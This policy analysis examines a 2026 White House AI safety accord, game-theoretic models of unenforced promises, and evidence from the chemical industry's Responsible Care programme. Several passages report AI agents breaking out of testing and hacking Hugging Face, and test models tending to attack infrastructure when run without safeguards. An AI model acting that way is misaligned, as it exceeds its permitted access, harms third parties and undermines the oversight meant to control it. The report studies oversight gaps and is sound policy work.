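The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) listed the five commitments the White House published that evening.

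| Deadline | Commitment | What meeting it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Particular staff are responsible, though they may lack the power to stop a test |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company has a contract, though the auditor may not have begun work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The company has given dates that outsiders can hold it to |
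| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company has written rules that an auditor could check |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Directors have discussed the controls |

The roadmap is probably the most useful commitment to outsiders, because the company has to announce it. The board meeting is the weakest, because a company that only "aims" to hold one can miss the date without breaking the commitment. Some companies could also meet several deadlines by relabelling what they already have. OpenAI's board, for example, already had a Safety and Security Committee, which was overseeing the company's review of the break-in in July.

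The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have standards for the auditor to check, and the board committees could review compliance before any auditor has reported. Stan pointed out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The published commitments leave most of the audit undefined. Accountants who audit a listed company follow established standards for what to check, have a legal right to see the books, and give an opinion that shareholders can read. An AI auditor hired under the accord has no agreed standard. The company can decide whether the auditor sees records of internal tests, talks to staff or examines models with no release date. It can also keep the findings private, and the accord does not specify what happens if the company rejects them.

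OpenAI agreed to more than this in July, when it announced that METR and Redwood would publish the terms, scope and findings of their work. If the auditors hired in December get similar terms, the deadline could lead to real scrutiny. But a short review of documents chosen by the company would also meet the deadline.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems right, since the 2023 commitments had no deadlines. But so far no company has publicly said that it changed a model because of the accord.

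### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the industry frontier | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| When checks happen | Before major public releases | During training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help attack the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
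| Internal checks and the board | Nothing comparable | An internal team and a board committee |
| Sharing information | A forum for standards and information about dangers | Regular meetings on standards |
| Security of model weights | Restricted access and a programme against insider threats | No separate promise |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | No |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | No |
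| Public reports on new models | Yes | No |
| Societal risks and benefits | Research and projects | No |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end date |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on what happens inside a company. In 2023 the companies promised to test models shortly before release, but a company could do that and still run its unreleased models unmonitored. The accord also covers training and makes specific people responsible for checking that the controls work. It does not lapse when a law on the same issues takes effect.

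The accord is weaker on what the public can find out. The signatories claim that their controls and audits will give "the public confidence", but they do not promise to publish anything about them. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories because those companies had promised public reports and published a good deal about their work. A researcher scoring the 2026 accord might find only the roadmaps. Five of the six signatories (all but xAI) also signed in 2023 and have not formally withdrawn, so their older promise to report on new models arguably still stands.

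### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the measures adopted since 2023 apply around a model's release, including AISI's and CAISI's tests and the early access in the June executive order. The prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, but it had no release date, so it might never have reached any of these checks.

Anthropic has also restricted a model internally. In November it limited its staff's use of one while it strengthened its monitoring.

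Never releasing a dangerous model has some advantages. Criminals cannot sign up to use it, and the company can watch a small number of users closely and shut the model down at once. But this does not stop the model from acting on its own or a thief from stealing its weights. Outsiders also lose most of their chances to examine the model.

Internal tests can even be less protected than the public product. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Its own researchers had been working without those protections.

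Whether the accord closes this gap depends on the meaning of "deployment", which it does not define. A company could read the word as covering any use of a model, including by its own staff, or only use by customers. The promise to stop models from hacking other systems is not limited to deployment, so the accord probably covers a repeat of the July break-in. However, an outside auditor can only check a company's unreleased models if it knows they exist, and no signatory has promised to give its auditor a full list. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state of California summaries of the risks from internal use, but those are confidential.

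### Self-regulation and its critics

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the document in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered.

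The four points fit what went wrong in July. OpenAI had good monitors but did not use them on the tests that needed them, a gap that an internal team with the right job would look for. Employees who thought executives were ignoring them would have had another way to raise concerns, because the board committee is supposed to hear from the people who run the controls. Companies can also act within weeks and revise their standards as models change, whereas a statute may be out of date. SB 53, for example, did not cover the break-in even though it was less than a year old.

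Trump also argued that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. This argument is weak, because AISI regularly examines frontier models, METR and Redwood had just investigated OpenAI's, and the accord itself depends on outside evaluators.

Critics think the companies' incentives are the real problem. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". He argued that developers gain from moving fast while the American people bear the consequences. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wanted OpenAI's management replaced. He expected its directors to do nothing, and wanted them held liable if so.

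The New York Times report supports this view. If executives did put the release schedule ahead of the employees' warnings, OpenAI's failure was due more to unwillingness to act than to the lack of a procedure. OpenAI already had a committee when the agents broke out, but a board committee helps only if its members are prepared to delay a product.

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer without a court or regulator ordering it to, so Pascal goes too far in calling liability and regulation the only way. But the pause came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and critics want safeguards that work before such an incident. The Senate bill blocked earlier on the day of the signing might have provided them, through enforceable standards and government access to models before release.

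Zuckerberg and Amodei, both signatories, called the accord "a start", and Amodei added that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. If the companies meet their deadlines and let auditors see unreleased models, Congress could later write into law an arrangement that had already been tried. That would be harder if nobody outside the companies had read the audits.

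## Why companies keep or break promises that nobody enforces

Critics of the White House accord think companies won't keep an unenforced promise because they have too much to gain from moving fast. A simple model makes that criticism more precise and shows what could change a company's decision.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that breaking a promise gains a company an amount G, for example from selling a model earlier. With probability p, somebody discovers the breach. The company then loses S in sanctions, such as fines, and R in reputation, which includes lost customers, staff and political goodwill. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

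G < p × (S + R)

A hypothetical company has promised six weeks of outside testing before each release. It would gain $40 million by skipping the tests. The figures in the table are imaginary and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | p | S | R | Expected loss | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 10% | 0 | 100 | 10 | Break |
| Thorough outside audit | 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 | Keep |
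| Small fine | 10% | 1 | 100 | 10.1 | Break |
| Large fine | 10% | 900 | 100 | 100 | Keep |
| Wide publicity | 10% | 0 | 300 | 30 | Break |
| Wide publicity and a limited audit | 20% | 0 | 300 | 60 | Keep |

The small fine, which equals the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, barely affects the company's choice. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine would have to exceed $300 million to change that choice. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be more than enough for a company with $30 billion in sales, which could owe $900 million.

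Audits also make fines and publicity more effective, because p multiplies both. But an audit raises p only if the findings reach somebody who can penalize the company for a breach. The auditors planned under the September accord may report only to the company's board, which could leave p almost unchanged.

G can also grow after a company makes its promise. A company gives up little by promising to pause while no AI model is dangerous enough to require it. By the time one is, the company may have billions of dollars at stake. It can then rewrite the promise openly, which probably damages its reputation less than a secret breach would. Rost identified such unilateral revision as a weakness of voluntary commitments. The model leaves out conscience and staff pressure, and some promises need no enforcement because keeping them is profitable.

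### When two companies compete

Competition makes promises harder to keep. Here are imaginary profits for two companies, A and B, that have made the same promise:

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 140 |
| **A breaks its promise** | A earns 140, B earns 20 | A earns 60, B earns 60 |

A earns 40 more by breaking its promise, whether or not B keeps its own. If B breaks its promise, A gains by doing the same because it stops losing customers to B. B faces the same choice, so both companies break their promises and earn 60 each, when keeping them would have earned each 100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in the first model, an expected penalty above 40 for each breach would solve it.

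It can also help if A makes its promise conditional, keeping it only as long as B does. If A could see a breach and match it at once, B would earn 100 by keeping its promise and 60 by breaking it, but never 140. In practice, A might learn of the breach only after B's release. B would then gain 40 once, but lose 40 on every later release because A would no longer hold back. B does at least as well by keeping its promise if, after each release, there is at least an even chance of another one like it. A company therefore has less reason to keep its promise if it expects its next model to decide the race.

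OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks that depend partly on what competitors do. This protects a careful company from losing out to less careful competitors, but it can also mean that one company's breach leads others to relax their safeguards. A company may also relax them because it wrongly suspects a competitor of a breach, or because a developer that never promised anything has released a dangerous model.

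### A model of voluntary safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models when such promises could work. Two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work costs nothing and is faster by a factor s, which is 1.5 in the main examples. The first developer to finish wins the prize, and the two share it if they finish together. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p_r, the risk of a disaster.

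Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it if there is a disaster, which has probability p_r. They are better off if both work safely when s × (1 − p_r) is less than 1, which at s = 1.5 means a disaster risk above 33%. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so unsafe work spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would gain from a rule that made them all work safely. Below 33%, they do better by taking risks, and above 78% they choose safety without a rule.

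Han and colleagues then let the developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and each developer follows one of five strategies:

- Commit, keep the promise and punish a partner that cheats.
- Commit and keep the promise, but never punish.
- Commit and cheat.
- Refuse to commit, and take risks openly.
- Refuse to commit, but work safely anyway.

Developers following either of the first two strategies take risks themselves if the other side refuses to commit. Punishment slows the cheater and also the punisher, whose slowdown varies between scenarios. In a second version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheaters. The simulation follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

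Without any rule, unsafe work spread when the risk was between 33% and 78%. Penalties for all unsafe work could prevent this, but if they were easy to impose and effective, they also suppressed risk-taking below 33%, where developers benefited from it. Commitments avoided both problems. Developers that openly took risks did best at low risk, those that kept and enforced their promises did best at intermediate risk, and those that worked safely without committing did best at high risk. With commitments, a regulator wouldn't need to know the level of risk in advance, which is an advantage with a new technology.

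The result depends on punishment. Some cheaters survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheater. Only joining is voluntary in this model, and Han and colleagues describe the commitments themselves as binding. The model therefore gives little support to the White House pledges of 2023 or the accord of 2026, which set no penalty for cheating. It fits SB 53 better, since California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework.

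The model also leaves out some of what matters most in AI. In it, developers always notice cheating, so p is effectively 1. An unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed, so a risky race would count as good for society even if the public bore most of the danger. Han and colleagues expected similar results with more than two developers, but the developers in their model learn by copying successful ones over many races. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, which may not get many chances to learn.

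### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have had decades to study an unenforced promise in another dangerous industry, chemicals. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American trade association for chemical companies, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care. The association's members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required them to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and as of 2000 the association had never expelled one for falling short. That year King and Lenox published the first major statistical study of the program, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

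King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. They found that firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by only about 2.

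That does not prove that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement between members and the rest of the industry was no longer statistically significant. This second method relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect, but it also found no evidence that the programme helped.

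In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead a company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They used such differences to estimate the effect of membership itself. In the final 2013 version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and a 7–9% increase in a few, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain.

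Research on accidents in the same period is more favourable. One estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%, while another is that it prevented 0.66. The simple model may explain why the programme worked better for accidents than for pollution. An explosion is hard to hide and damages the company's own plant, whereas researchers needed years to establish which companies were polluting more than their competitors.

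### Did outside certification help?

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify its members, which should have raised p. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

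What the auditors checked probably matters. In a draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could pass without polluting less. The draft also reviewed research on ISO 14001, a similar international standard. Two of the most careful studies found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others, so this kind of audit doesn't always fail.

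The American Chemistry Council advertises audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 in its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Without data on comparable non-members, these figures don't show whether the programme caused the fall.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. Its industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". King added in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have impartial checks and a forum for revising their rules. Evidence on voluntary environmental programmes is mixed, according to EPA (2016). An early study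 of the agency's 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals found that participants cut emissions more than non-participants, but later studies found little evidence of this.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that companies and governments can learn from them before anyone writes a law. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the White House's endorsement in 2023 might ease fears that sharing safety information would break antitrust law. Five days after the first pledges, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. Pledges also gave legislators terms to use. The EU Code and SB 53 both build on the safety frameworks and risk thresholds that companies had promised at Seoul, so many developers already had a document to adapt when the rules arrived.

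Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, Vidovic and colleagues reported, so the programme did not permanently prevent regulation. Regulators may have learned from the programme what was practical, or they may have acted because it was failing. Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing a change in corporate practice could even increase public support for requiring it by law, depending on people's politics.

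The evidence that voluntary programmes delay regulation is more direct. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people how far they supported various strict environmental rules (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019). Learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Companies may intend this effect when they make a pledge. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cited research, based on once-confidential industry documents, that concluded Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* also implies that self-regulation postpones public rules, though it saves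 administrative costs.

These experiments concerned the environment, and AI pledges may reassure people less. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI were still pressing the issue in September 2026, more than three years after the first pledges. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called recent misconduct by AI agents a "warning shot".

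A pledge can shape a later law and also make it less urgent. In the United States, the influence on legislation is easier to see in the states, while the loss of urgency is easier to see at the federal level, where Duball expected major developers to keep regulating themselves after the September accord.

### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

The two industries had similar reasons to make promises. Nash found that trade associations adopt environmental codes when the public sees their industry as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, as many people now see AI. In both industries, one company's accident can damage the reputation of all the others. Lenox (2004) warned in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a whole industry shares the harm from a failure, individual companies may leave the work of preventing it to others.

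Some differences favour AI. Six companies signed the September accord, while Responsible Care had about 160 member firms in 1996. A small group can watch its members more easily. Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, also test AI models, though they can't order a shutdown as the nuclear regulator can.

Other differences make promises about AI harder to rely on. Regulation left American nuclear operators with little competition, whereas AI developers compete intensely. A chemical company usually knows what its plant emits, while an AI developer may make a promise about a model that does not exist yet.

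The finding on certification is the most applicable here, because the accord's auditors will assess companies' controls, much as the chemical industry's auditors assessed management systems. Confirming that a company has a monitoring team does not show that its models misbehave less often.

King and Lenox's study would also be hard to repeat for AI. They could measure broken promises because the law made thousands of factories, both members and non-members, publish their emissions every year. No law makes AI developers publish how often their unreleased models misbehave. Also, most of the leading developers that have avoided the international pledges are Chinese companies working under different rules.
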